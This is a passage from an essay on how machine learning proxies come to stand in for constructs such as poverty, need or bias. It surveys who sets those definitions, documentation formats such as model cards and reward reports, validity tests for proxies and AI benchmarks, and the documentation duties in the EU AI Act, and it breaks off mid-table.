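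### Predicting "poverty" from phone records

Mussgnug's *AI Operationalism* explains the same habit differently. *Operationalism* goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, such as the steps for measuring length. A few years earlier, the psychologist Edwin Boring had defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure.

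Mussgnug's main case is a 2015 study of Rwanda by Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues. They phoned about 900 mobile subscribers, asked them a few questions about their possessions, and combined the answers into a wealth index. Then they trained a model to predict the index from call records. The predictions, averaged by district, correlated at 0.92 with a large household survey. Blumenstock and colleagues describe this as predicting poverty and wealth, and say little about how the index relates to either.

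The index is modeled on one from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which is based on assets such as housing, televisions and cars. These assets change slowly, so the index is a poor guide to a sudden crisis, although frequent, timely estimates are the main selling point of such models. Development agencies don't often use it to make policy. Mussgnug argues that it became the standard target in this field because it is freely available, and because phone and satellite data predict it better than they predict income or consumption.

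Calling the target "poverty" hides the difference between poverty and the wealth index that the model predicts. It also makes the model sound useful to governments, which want to reduce poverty. Mussgnug does not accuse anyone of planning this, but he doubts that carelessness fully explains it. The shorthand seems to be most common where the target is convenient and its relevance is doubtful. Researchers also don't need to know the theory of poverty to write that they predict the wealth index.

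Neither point is conclusive, because Mussgnug gives examples but does not count how often each kind of study uses the shorthand, and researchers may simply be copying their field's usual wording. Still, a habit can be useful to people who did not adopt it for that reason, and its usefulness would help explain why it has persisted despite years of advice about measurement.

He rejects the idea that these researchers really believe poverty is only an index. He finds no evidence that they do, and it would be a bizarre thing to believe about a subject Aristotle and Confucius already discussed. Hildebrandt puts more emphasis on belief, but their views are closer than they seem. She says that people who build targeted advertising probably know their data are only proxies, and that admitting it would hurt the business. If that is right, a course on measurement will change little as long as the shorthand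 remains profitable.

Mussgnug's most important point is that defining a concept by its proxy shields the proxy from criticism. Suppose a farmer in Rwanda says that being poor is mainly about debt and illness. This is a reason to doubt the index if the index is one way to measure poverty, but not if the project defines "poverty" as the index, because then the farmer is talking about something else. Mussgnug does see a use for explicit, provisional definitions in new areas of research, where researchers must settle on something to study before they can make progress. One of the poverty papers states that "poverty" will refer to a particular index throughout, so readers at least know which definition to dispute.

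### Who settles what

Many people have a share in a definition, and they rarely sit in the same room.

| Who | What they can settle | An example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and clients | The aim, the budget and when to stop | A client would not pay to have vehicle labels cross-checked |
| Data owners | Which outcomes are available to choose from | Car dealers seldom reported which loans they had approved |
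| Developers | The target, the features, the weights and the cut-off | A data scientist swapped heart disease for kidney function |
| Dataset curators | Categories and selections that later projects inherit | The mushroom dataset put unknown species with the poisonous ones |
| Platforms | Which behaviour they record and what it counts as | A thumbs-up became part of a chatbot's reward |
| Legislators and regulators | Which goals and methods are allowed | US law kept the car-finance company from looking up exact credit scores without consent |

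The table omits annotators because paid annotators usually apply definitions made by their clients, as the fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia showed.

The people with formal authority over a policy may not be the ones who define it in practice. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes the legal scholar Danielle Citron's work on government software. When officials hand over a policy that is too vague to code, programmers make their own judgement calls and in effect define the policy themselves. The same chapter mentions a system for deciding who should get a state-funded carer. In the form's field for foot problems, an assessor entered that a person had none because the person was an amputee. The assessor could see what the answer should mean but had no way to record it.

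Users of a platform have even less power of definition. Hildebrandt distinguishes the developers who build a recommender system, the companies that deploy it and the people who receive the recommendations. The first two groups determine what the third can do. A listener on a music service can refuse to click, but cannot change what the service takes a click to mean and does not know which songs the service left out.

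A platform can also control the evidence. Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked Facebook users to share the political advertisements they saw, and found that many were missing from Facebook's public library of advertisements. Facebook threatened legal action in 2020 and closed the researchers' accounts. It later threatened AlgorithmWatch, a group studying Instagram's news feed, claiming that the project broke Facebook's terms of service and data protection law. Hildebrandt finds those claims debatable, but AlgorithmWatch could not afford to contest them and ended the project.

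Legislators influence these choices indirectly. According to Hildebrandt, the rule of law limits the goals and rewards developers can choose for a learning system, but does not decide the goal itself. In 2021 she objected to a draft of the EU's AI Act because it excluded general-purpose AI. Small firms that built products on such models would have had to answer for design decisions made by the few companies able to develop them. The final Act gave those companies duties, but a firm that builds on someone else's model still inherits that model's definitions.

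### What machine learning papers say they value

Developers borrow many of their targets and tests from published research, so researchers' priorities also shape definitions. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented a property of the work as desirable, which yielded more than 3,500 sentences and 59 values.

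| What the paper expressed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Some link between the project and a social need | 15% |
| Discussion of possible harm | 1% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 4 per cent made a rigorous attempt to connect the research to a social need, and 68 per cent did not mention one. The share with a corporate author rose from 24 per cent in the earlier years to 55 per cent in the later years. When funding is also counted, 79 per cent of the later papers had ties to companies and 81 per cent had ties to universities.

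Birhane and colleagues conclude that researchers define and apply the leading values in ways that tend to centralize power. The counts alone can't show this, because a paper that proves a theorem about optimization has little reason to discuss justice, and a researcher may care about things that don't fit in a conference paper. They base the claim on close reading, and other readers could interpret the papers differently. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87 per cent of their decisions about sentences, but a stricter measure showed only moderate agreement on which values a paper contained. The survey does establish that a paper could become highly influential in this field without explaining whom it was meant to help. All the papers predate 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work.

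A newer survey covers far more papers in much less depth. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision papers emphasized performance, generalizability and novelty, while fields such as human-computer interaction were more likely to mention openness. Across the AI fields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that researchers now express their values more clearly. This may reflect a change in how researchers write abstracts more than in what they care about.

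Birhane and colleagues had already identified a weakness in this method. When they tried automatic labelling, it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those that authors express indirectly. The word lists did reasonably well in Jiang and colleagues' own tests, but they were measured against labels that two of the researchers had agreed on for 1,032 sentences. "Research value" is also a construct, and someone had to decide what counted as one.

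### Attempts to share the power

International development has more experience than machine learning of consulting the people a measure affects. Mussgnug reports that experts who choose a poverty measure often consult both officials and the people affected, and cites work on Colombia's national index. The economist Amartya Sen and others had earlier challenged equating poverty with income below a set line and progress with gross domestic product. Their challenge gave researchers a reason to ask poor people what the usual measures left out.

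In *participatory design*, the people affected by a system help build it. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a service that takes surplus food from donors to charities. Donors, volunteers, charities and the service's staff each helped build a small model of their own views on who should get a delivery, and the models voted on each donation. The participants considered the process fairer, and the resulting rule distributed food more equitably. They substantially influenced who counted as a deserving recipient, but the researchers had designed the voting method, and the service could ignore the recommendations.

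AI companies have tried something similar on a larger scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge answers, and used it to train a small model. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and maths.

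The exercise had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. The company later added one principle from it, about disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's staff had decided whom to ask, which submissions to remove and how to reword the rest for training, and they also chose which principle would reach paying customers. In 2025, OpenAI reported a comparable exercise for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes proposed based on the public's answers and declined others.

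The planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" helps compare these cases. Its top rungs are for people who can make or block a decision. Consultation is in the middle, which Arnstein called tokenism, because those in charge may listen and then do as they like. By that standard, the food service's participants rank fairly high, and the people consulted on the chatbot principles rank in the middle.

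Publishing a constitution or a Model Spec is useful even when the public has no part in writing it, because outsiders can compare the text with what the chatbot does and argue about the wording. Hildebrandt values legislation partly for this reason, since a law in ordinary language is explicit and open to challenge. But voters can't replace a company as they can a legislature, and the company can rewrite its document whenever it wants. The document also has to be turned into comparisons, rubrics and reward scores before it affects a model. If it says that answers should be "helpful", whoever writes the rubric decides most of what that word means.

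### When nobody decides

Definitions often become standard without anyone deciding that they should. One team measured poverty in Rwanda with an asset index that was available, others copied it because it was easy to predict, and owning few assets became the standard definition of poverty there.

This is a good objection to the idea that a developer imposes a worldview. It is weaker against the claim that power is involved, because people can have the power to change a definition without ever using it. A manager who could have asked for a different target, but did not, has still allowed the old one to remain. Drift also makes the result harder to challenge. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that software tends to disperse accountability because no one seems to have made the decision.

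It may be impossible to say who decided on a definition even when it is clear who could change it. At the car-finance company, many people shaped the target, but the company had the power to halt the project and did so. An organization can deal with drift in the definition by making one person responsible for approving it before anyone uses the system. That person would often be approving other people's compromises, but an applicant would at least know where to send a complaint.

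### Technical choices and value judgements

Another objection is that many choices in machine learning are simply technical. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that no part of machine learning can be free of values. Sterkenburg sets out her argument and replies to it in *Values in Machine Learning*.

Johnson starts from the fact that data never determine a single conclusion. A program that has seen 100 examples needs an assumption to handle the next one. Engineers prefer assumptions that are simple or fit what is already known. Johnson argues that no firm line separates these preferences from social values, even though they look purely scientific. Her example is a sleeping drug that regulators approved although the trials had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as the standard was simpler, and women took doses that were too high.

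She also argues from the cost of mistakes. Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a shape is a person. Acting on the estimate is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the program switches on an office light and the two mistakes are equally annoying, the threshold is 0.5. If it brakes a car and missing a person is 999 times as bad as braking for nothing, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.001, but the figure of 999 can't be learned from data about shapes.

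Sterkenburg replies mainly to the first argument. Some assumptions have good scientific reasons behind them. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from American mail, and designed it on the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in other parts. This is a belief about images, and it improves accuracy. Sterkenburg thinks saying so is more illuminating than calling everything value-laden.

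Sterkenburg concedes, though, that LeCun's team also had to choose a measure of error. Their training method ruled out simply counting mistakes, so they used a smoother measure, but the evidence did not determine which one. He concludes that considerations other than truth, such as convenience, inevitably enter the design of a learning algorithm. He leaves open whether convenience belongs with social and ethical values.

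The dispute matters less to Hildebrandt's case than it may seem, because Sterkenburg deliberately limits his argument to the learning algorithm. He accepts that choosing a problem and collecting data for it involve value judgements, and most proxies enter at those stages. His reply does help to limit the demand for participation, since the public doesn't need to help choose the starting values of a neural network.

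A choice that looks technical can still matter. Recording age in decades instead of years regrouped a clinic's patients, and a training setting determined how often a chatbot gave the answer that a minority preferred. It is more practical to test whether a different choice would change what happens to people than to first settle what counts as a value. Developers can often do this by running both versions.

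### Who turns up

Participation has its own proxy problem, because the people who attend stand for everyone affected. Suppose the clinic with two groups of 1,000 patients holds an evening meeting to choose between cost and illness as its target. Ten per cent of group A attends, but only 3 per cent of group B, whose members live further away, which is also why their bills are lower. If everyone votes for the target that favours their own group, group A wins by 100 votes to 30.

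The clinic could invite a random sample from each group and pay for transport. That would correct the imbalance in who takes part, but participants may still know little about prediction. How much this matters depends on what the clinic asks them. A patient from group B can explain, without knowing any statistics, that the bus doesn't run on clinic days, which the developer could not have learned from the billing records. Asking the same patient to choose between two error measures would be much less useful.

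Even well-informed participants may not agree. If "need" is an essentially contested concept, as Hildebrandt's use of Gallie suggests, more discussion may only make the disagreement clearer, and somebody will have to decide. For a public hospital, an elected authority may have a better claim to do that than a workshop of twenty volunteers. In her slides, Hildebrandt calls for participation but does not say how to choose the participants or what to do when they disagree.

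These difficulties are reasons not to treat a consultation as permission, but they don't show that developers should decide alone, since developers are even less representative and may know less about the lives their systems affect. Where participation is impractical, developers can at least be asked to justify their choices. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that all who make highly consequential decisions about people, including private firms, owe them a justification for how they decide. An employer who consistently picked staff by the colour of their shoes would fail that test, and so would one who could not justify using sales revenue as a measure of a good employee.

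## How proxy decisions can be recorded and tested

A patient from group B asks the clinic why she didn't get a nurse. The clinic shows her how its model works. The model predicted that her care would cost 6.3 next year, mainly because she rarely saw a doctor last year, and the cut-off was 7. This explanation is complete and correct, but she can't tell from it whether cost is a good measure of need. To dispute the use of cost, she has to know that the clinic chose it to stand for need, why the clinic expected the two to match, and what else it could have used.

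Hildebrandt (2022), in *The New 'Methodenstreit' in ML*, distinguishes the causes of a decision from the reasons for it. She grants that an account of how a program computed its output can help people contest the facts behind a decision, but the account gives only causes, and a justification has to give reasons. She is interested in the "upstream design decisions that make a difference", which people make before the program learns anything.

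Explanations of how a model works can still expose a bad target, as the asthma rule did for Caruana's team. But to understand why asthma seemed to lower the risk, the team also had to know how the hospitals had cared for these patients.

The argument applies to all three kinds of learning because explaining a program's computation always means treating the proxy as given. A clustering program puts a patient in one group because her record is closest to that group's average, given the chosen features and units. A reinforcement learning program phones a customer because that call has the highest expected reward under the chosen reward function. Neither explanation shows whether the features or the reward made sense.

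Hildebrandt's slides use "proxy" very broadly. Their examples include income as a proxy for well-being, labelled X-rays as a proxy for correct diagnoses, and even the weights inside a neural network as a proxy for correlations. A record of every such proxy would be too long to use, so a team can limit its record to choices where another reasonable option would change what happens to people.

### What a record should contain

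A usable record needs six entries: the construct, the proxy, the alternatives the team rejected, who decided, the assumption that links the proxy to the construct, and the evidence that would refute that assumption. The table gives these entries for three invented systems. The idea for the water monitor comes from *Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021), which mentions a project that looked for unusual water use at a supermarket chain to detect faults.

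| Entry | Clinic's cost model (supervised) | Water monitor (unsupervised) | Sales-call program (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Need for a nurse's help | A fault that wastes water | Lasting value of a call to the firm and the customer |
| Proxy | Cost of care next year | Hourly use far from the shop's usual pattern | One point per sale |
| Rejected alternative | Number of chronic conditions, because another computer system held the diagnoses | Distance from the chain's average, because shops differ in size | One point per sale that stands after 60 days, because the feedback would come too late |
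| Who decided | Programme manager, advised by the data team | Maintenance manager and an engineer | Head of sales |
| Linking assumption | Equally sick patients cost about the same | Most faults look unusual, and most unusual use is a fault | Customers rarely regret buying |
| Refuting evidence | At the same predicted cost, one group is clearly sicker | Engineers find no more faults at flagged shops than at shops picked at random | More than 5 per cent of buyers cancel within 60 days |

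The clinic could test its assumption in a few days. A nurse would read 50 files from each group, all with predicted costs near 7, and rate how much help each patient needs. If the ratings averaged 7 in group A and 10 in group B, the assumption would fail. The clinic should write down in advance how large a difference would count as failure, because it is easy to explain away a result after seeing it.

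A leak that began before the water monitor's records would look normal, so engineers checking the monitor also have to visit some shops it never flagged.

Listing the rejected alternatives helps people challenge the system by showing what else was possible. It also helps the team notice when a reason for rejecting one no longer applies. For example, if the clinic merges its two computer systems, it can no longer cite their separation as a reason for leaving out the diagnoses.

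Guerdan and colleagues offer a way to find the assumptions in supervised models. The team building the model draws a diagram of the features, anything people know that is missing from the data, the decision, the construct and the proxy, with an arrow wherever one may affect another. An arrow from the decision to the outcome is a warning that past decisions shaped the records. Leaving that arrow out assumes that the decision has no effect on the outcome. The diagram does not cover clustering or reinforcement learning.

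### Four existing formats

Developers have several formats for documenting their work. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) compares datasheets for data, model cards for trained models, and reward reports for whatever a system optimizes. Enni and Assent offer another format, a set of questions to answer while designing a model.

| Format | What it records well | What it leaves out about the proxy |
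|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it | Why a later project uses one of its columns as a target |
| Model card | A finished model's intended uses, test results and limitations | Rejected targets, and evidence that would count against the chosen one |
| Enni and Assent's questions | The reasons for eight design choices | Separate entries for the target and for who chose it |
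| Reward report | The reward, how designers measure and weight its parts, and later changes | Rejected rewards, except in an optional comparison |

Enni and Assent ask about the model's objective, its training data, how the data represent each case, the type of model, how to compare competing versions, the learning algorithm, the form of the output and the final evaluation. They liken the answers to preregistering an experiment, in which scientists publish their plan before collecting results. It is useful to learn that a written expectation was wrong. For example, developers of image-recognition networks expected them to build up a picture from increasingly complex shapes, but experiments showed that the networks relied heavily on texture.

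Their worked example also shows a gap in the questions. The example is an invented program that sorts social media pictures by the objects in them. Its designers justify using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web pictures, by saying it should resemble the pictures the program will process. None of the eight questions leads them to ask whether ImageNet's categories are the ones that social media users want.

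In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues argue that documentation of data and models does not capture the effects of the objective. Two navigation services can use identical traffic predictions and still send drivers along different roads, because one minimizes travel time and the other minimizes fuel use. Deployed systems also change as developers retrain them on new data, so a single description soon goes out of date.

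In a reward report, designers explain why they chose each measure, under what conditions it is valid, how they scaled the parts of the reward, and which measures they monitor but leave out of the reward. They also record known failures and how users can contest a decision. The report lists "update triggers", events that require the designers to revisit it, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. A changelog keeps the earlier versions.

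This comes closest to the six entries, but it instructs designers to describe their intent by translating the numerical objective into words. A designer who starts from "one point per sale" may write that the goal is to increase sales, which only repeats the proxy. Writing down the construct first would avoid this.

Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, to write a report on it. Users could mark its replies as inappropriate or off-topic, and Meta planned to use this feedback to improve later versions. Writing the report raised questions about who could veto the chatbot's release, which outputs would make Meta take it offline, and which measures counted as success, such as the length of a conversation or the ratio of negative to positive feedback.

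### How fully developers fill them in

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards that were on the site in October 2022. About 74 per cent had a section on training, but only 17 per cent had one on limitations and 15 per cent had one on evaluation. More than half of the models on the site had no card.

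In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models in January 2026. They found model cards for 498 and safety-related fields for 376. But many of the safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, and don't describe a test or an observed failure.

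Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to convert the pages of 97,940 models into standardized inventories. The required fields, which identify the model, were complete, but fields for limitations and responsible use were often weak or missing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in 100 model cards. Over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60 per cent covered uses outside the model's scope.

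*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that 86 per cent of the 100 most-downloaded datasets had cards with every recommended section, against 8 per cent of those with no downloads. Among Chae and colleagues' 500 models, downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how often model cards used safety and governance terms. The two findings are compatible because all 500 models were already popular. Within that group, the developer mattered more than downloads, and cards from Meta and Google used many more of these terms than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models.

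These surveys mostly count headings or keywords, which are a proxy for good documentation. A card can mention bias and include a table of results without explaining why anyone chose the target. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the information in these documents as often vague. None of the surveys' figures cover rejected alternatives or what evidence would count against the chosen target, so they show only indirectly how well proxy choices are documented. Still, a developer who leaves the limitations section blank has probably not recorded what would show that the target was a poor choice.

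### Testing a proxy's validity

Jacobs and Wallach set out one test of reliability, meaning whether a measurement is repeatable, and seven tests of construct validity. The table applies each test to the employer who uses sales revenue to measure how good a salesperson is.

| Test | Question | A check the employer could run |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Do repeated measurements agree if nothing has changed? | Compare people's rankings in odd and even months |
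| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Show the ten highest and ten lowest names to people who work with them |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover all of the construct and nothing else? | List what "good" includes and mark what revenue misses or adds |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the construct? | Compare revenue with ratings from colleagues |
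| Discriminant validity | Does it track something else too closely? | Compare revenue with the size of the accounts each person inherited |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes that are not part of it? | See whether customers of high earners stay longer |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have good reason to believe about the construct? | See whether revenue rises after training that is known to improve selling |
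| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Run a trial and watch whether staff stop helping one another |

Content validity has three parts. The employer has to say which meaning of "good salesperson" it is using, include the right components, and combine them in the right way. If it adds revenue to hours spent training colleagues, for example, it assumes that enough of one makes up for a lack of the other.

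Many American school districts use "value-added" models, which score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach discuss two cases from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, who had taught for 26 years, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which raises doubts about the scores' reliability. Sarah Wysocki received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents, which suggests poor convergent validity. Two cases can't show how common these problems are, but a district could check reliability by comparing every teacher's scores across two years.

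Agreement with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is sound. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with other tools that predict arrests, and all of them could be wrong about crime in the same way.

A test of predictive validity checks a measure against outcomes outside it, so it differs from a test of accuracy on records set aside from training. Obermeyer and colleagues ran such a test when they compared the illnesses of patients with the same predicted cost.

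The checks also work without labels. A clinic can test the reliability of a grouping by repeating it on other patients or with age measured in decades. It can test predictive validity by checking whether the grouping predicts an outcome the program didn't use. To test a reward, a developer can ask experts to rank a sample of the program's behaviour and compare their ranking with the reward's. The developer has to repeat this test during training, as the example of the agreeable chatbot showed.

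A proxy can do well on some of these tests and badly on others, and somebody still has to decide whether it is good enough for its purpose.

### Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A benchmark is also a proxy, because its questions and scoring rule stand for an ability such as reasoning or a quality such as safety. Its faults can affect the models developers build and release, since developers use benchmarks to choose training data and decide which model to release.

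*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam. Students take it without calculators, so it uses numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score may not predict how a model handles larger ones.

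*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review and concludes that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". That goes further than the review supports, because a benchmark without published evidence of validity may still be valid, and someone has to test it to find out.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did this on a large scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings, and compared those rankings. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank models in a similar order, a version of convergent validity, and should agree less with benchmarks for other concepts, a version of discriminant validity.

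The results were often poor on both counts. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often ranked models quite differently. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks for each concept agreed among themselves. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared test format predicted agreement better (coefficient 0.28) than a shared concept did (0.14). Benchmarks that used a language model to judge free-form answers agreed especially closely. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to question the use of such judges.

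Desai and colleagues also devised a test for a benchmark that may have the wrong name:

relabelling statistic = (average correlation with benchmarks for another concept) − (average correlation with benchmarks for its own concept)

The calculation ignores the sign of each correlation. A result above zero suggests that the other name fits better. For the salespeople, if revenue correlates at 0.8 with the size of inherited accounts and at 0.3 with colleagues' ratings, the statistic is 0.5, which suggests that "good accounts" describes the measure better than "good salesperson".

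They applied it to BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (statistic 0.15, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so a company could improve a model's reasoning and present the higher score as a reduction in bias.

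A second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, agreed more with tests of knowledge, with a statistic of 0.14. This is weaker evidence than the BBQ result, because the researchers chose the comparison after noticing the pattern in the same data, whereas the suspicion about BBQ came from an earlier study. By contrast, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, fitted its own name far better than any of the three alternatives the researchers tried.

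Safety benchmarks may agree poorly because they are bad measures, or because "safety" covers several properties that don't vary together. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which raises scores on many tests at once, so BBQ may track overall ability more than reasoning. Whichever of the two it tracks, its accuracy score is a doubtful measure of bias.

The study took about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, but later checks can take much less computing time. The researchers released their data, so the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings.

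### Objections to keeping records

A detailed model card does not prove that the developers considered their choices at the time, because a team can write one after the project ends and present whatever it built as the plan. Software makes this easier. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes using a language model to write cards from a model's files and the paper about it, though considerably more sections stayed empty without the paper. Outsiders can also write detailed cards, and in a study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee did so for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation.

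Dating the record before training begins would help, as it does when researchers preregister a study. A team could still improvise, provided it logs each change and the reason for it. At CarCorp, such a log would have recorded each step from lead quality to credit scores. Someone could still invent the reasons, but outsiders with access to the data can rerun the test in the log's last entry without relying on anyone's account of the meetings.

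Records also take time, although a basic one doesn't take much. The 42 cards took an average of 40 minutes each and ran to about 600 words. Downloads of the models they described then rose moderately compared with similar models, so developers may gain something from the effort. Tools that show a proxy's relevance beside its performance could fill in part of the record as the team works. Testing takes more work, and Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that it can be time-consuming. It makes sense to match the effort to the stakes, running every test on a model for bail decisions but only a few on one that sorts holiday photographs.

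The most serious objection is that a record doesn't make a bad proxy good. The three medical teams that Kernahan and colleagues criticized had all described the faults in their targets, and they published their models anyway. A record changes the outcome only if somebody has to act on it. The team can name a person who must stop the system if evidence refuting the proxy appears. Reward reports allow for something similar, since an update can be triggered when a group with the power to demand an audit does so.

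### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that predictive optimization systems should not be used unless their developers can justify them. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. An example is a college admitting the applicants with the highest predicted grades. The definition excludes a model that imitates past admissions decisions, because it copies people's judgements rather than predicting an outcome.

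Researchers collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages. They picked eight with serious consequences, including tools for bail, child welfare, hiring and credit, and checked each for seven shortcomings.

| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because of a move to another city, so extra tutoring won't help |
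| The target differs from the construct | Arrests stand for crime |
| The training data don't match the place of use | In some areas that use a national bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| People's futures are hard to predict | A sepsis tool's maker claimed a score of at least 0.76, but a later study found 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If groups reoffend at different rates, risk scores that mean the same for each group will produce unequal rates of false alarms |
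| Proper appeals cost money | Explaining and reviewing decisions uses up the savings from automation |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their own |

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations of system and shortcoming. They conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and the organizations using their tools should have to justify those tools. At present, critics have to show harm case by case. The paper comes with 27 questions for developers to answer before anyone uses such a system.

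Shifting the burden of proof is reasonable, because a developer has the data and a person refused a loan does not. The claim that redesign can't easily fix these faults is harder to accept. The researchers chose both the systems and the criticisms, and where direct evidence was missing they relied on similar systems or their own analysis. They are right that a target rarely matches its construct exactly, but the size of the mismatch can vary greatly, as changing the target from cost to chronic conditions showed. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

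One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Suppose the clinic holds a draw for its 500 places among patients with a predicted cost of at least 3.5. The draw would include 700 people from group A, with needs of 4 or more, and 600 from group B, with needs of 5 or more. On average, 269 people from group A and 231 from group B would get a place, compared with 400 and 100 when the clinic ranked everyone by cost.

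The minimum standard is still a proxy, however, and it remains stricter for group B. The lottery also gives places to many people with modest needs, so the total need of those enrolled falls from 4,400 to about 3,600. If the clinic can measure need directly, ranking patients by need is better on both counts. A lottery is more attractive when nobody has a measure good enough to rank people by.

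## What the law requires developers to disclose

Few developers voluntarily document their proxies well, so what outsiders learn about a model's target depends largely on the law. A rule's usefulness depends on whether it covers the choice of proxy, who must disclose that choice, and to whom. European law comes closest to requiring a useful record, but the people a model affects will rarely see it.

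### A fraud model trained on past investigations

Suppose a European city pays housing benefit to 10,000 households. It buys a model that scores each application or renewal for fraud risk. An investigator checks the claims with the highest scores, and the city withholds payment until the check is finished. The company that built the model trained it on the city's records, labelling a household "fraud" if a past investigation had ended in an order to repay money and "not fraud" otherwise.

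This label differs from fraud because people also have to repay money after honest mistakes, and because households that nobody investigated count as honest. Suppose a city's households are split equally between north and south, and 200 in each half have claimed too much. Investigators check a random one in five households in the north but only one in 25 in the south. They would find about 40 cases in the north and 8 in the south, so the model would learn that northern households are five times as risky. The rate among checked households would be 4 per cent in both halves, so the company could avoid this error by training only on those households.

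Marta lives in the north. When she applies to renew her benefit, the model flags her claim.

### The record the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from *deployers*, who use it. Here the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. Most of the Act's documentation duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems.

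Article 10(2), as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to attend to their design choices, their labelling, and their assumptions about what "the data are supposed to measure and represent". This covers the choice of proxy, so the company would have to state that it treats a repayment order as a sign of fraud and the lack of one as a sign of honesty. The second assumption looks weak once written down, because investigators had checked only 1,200 of the 10,000 households.

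The European Commission's *Annex IV* to the Act also lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, including the "rationale and assumptions" behind key design choices and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The table compares these duties with the six entries that a usable record of a proxy needs.

| Entry | Closest duty in the AI Act | What a provider could still leave out |
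|---|---|---|
| Construct | State the intended purpose and what the data should represent | A definition of "fraud" that separates it from honest mistakes |
| Proxy | State what the system optimizes for and how people labelled the data | Little, if the provider answers fully |
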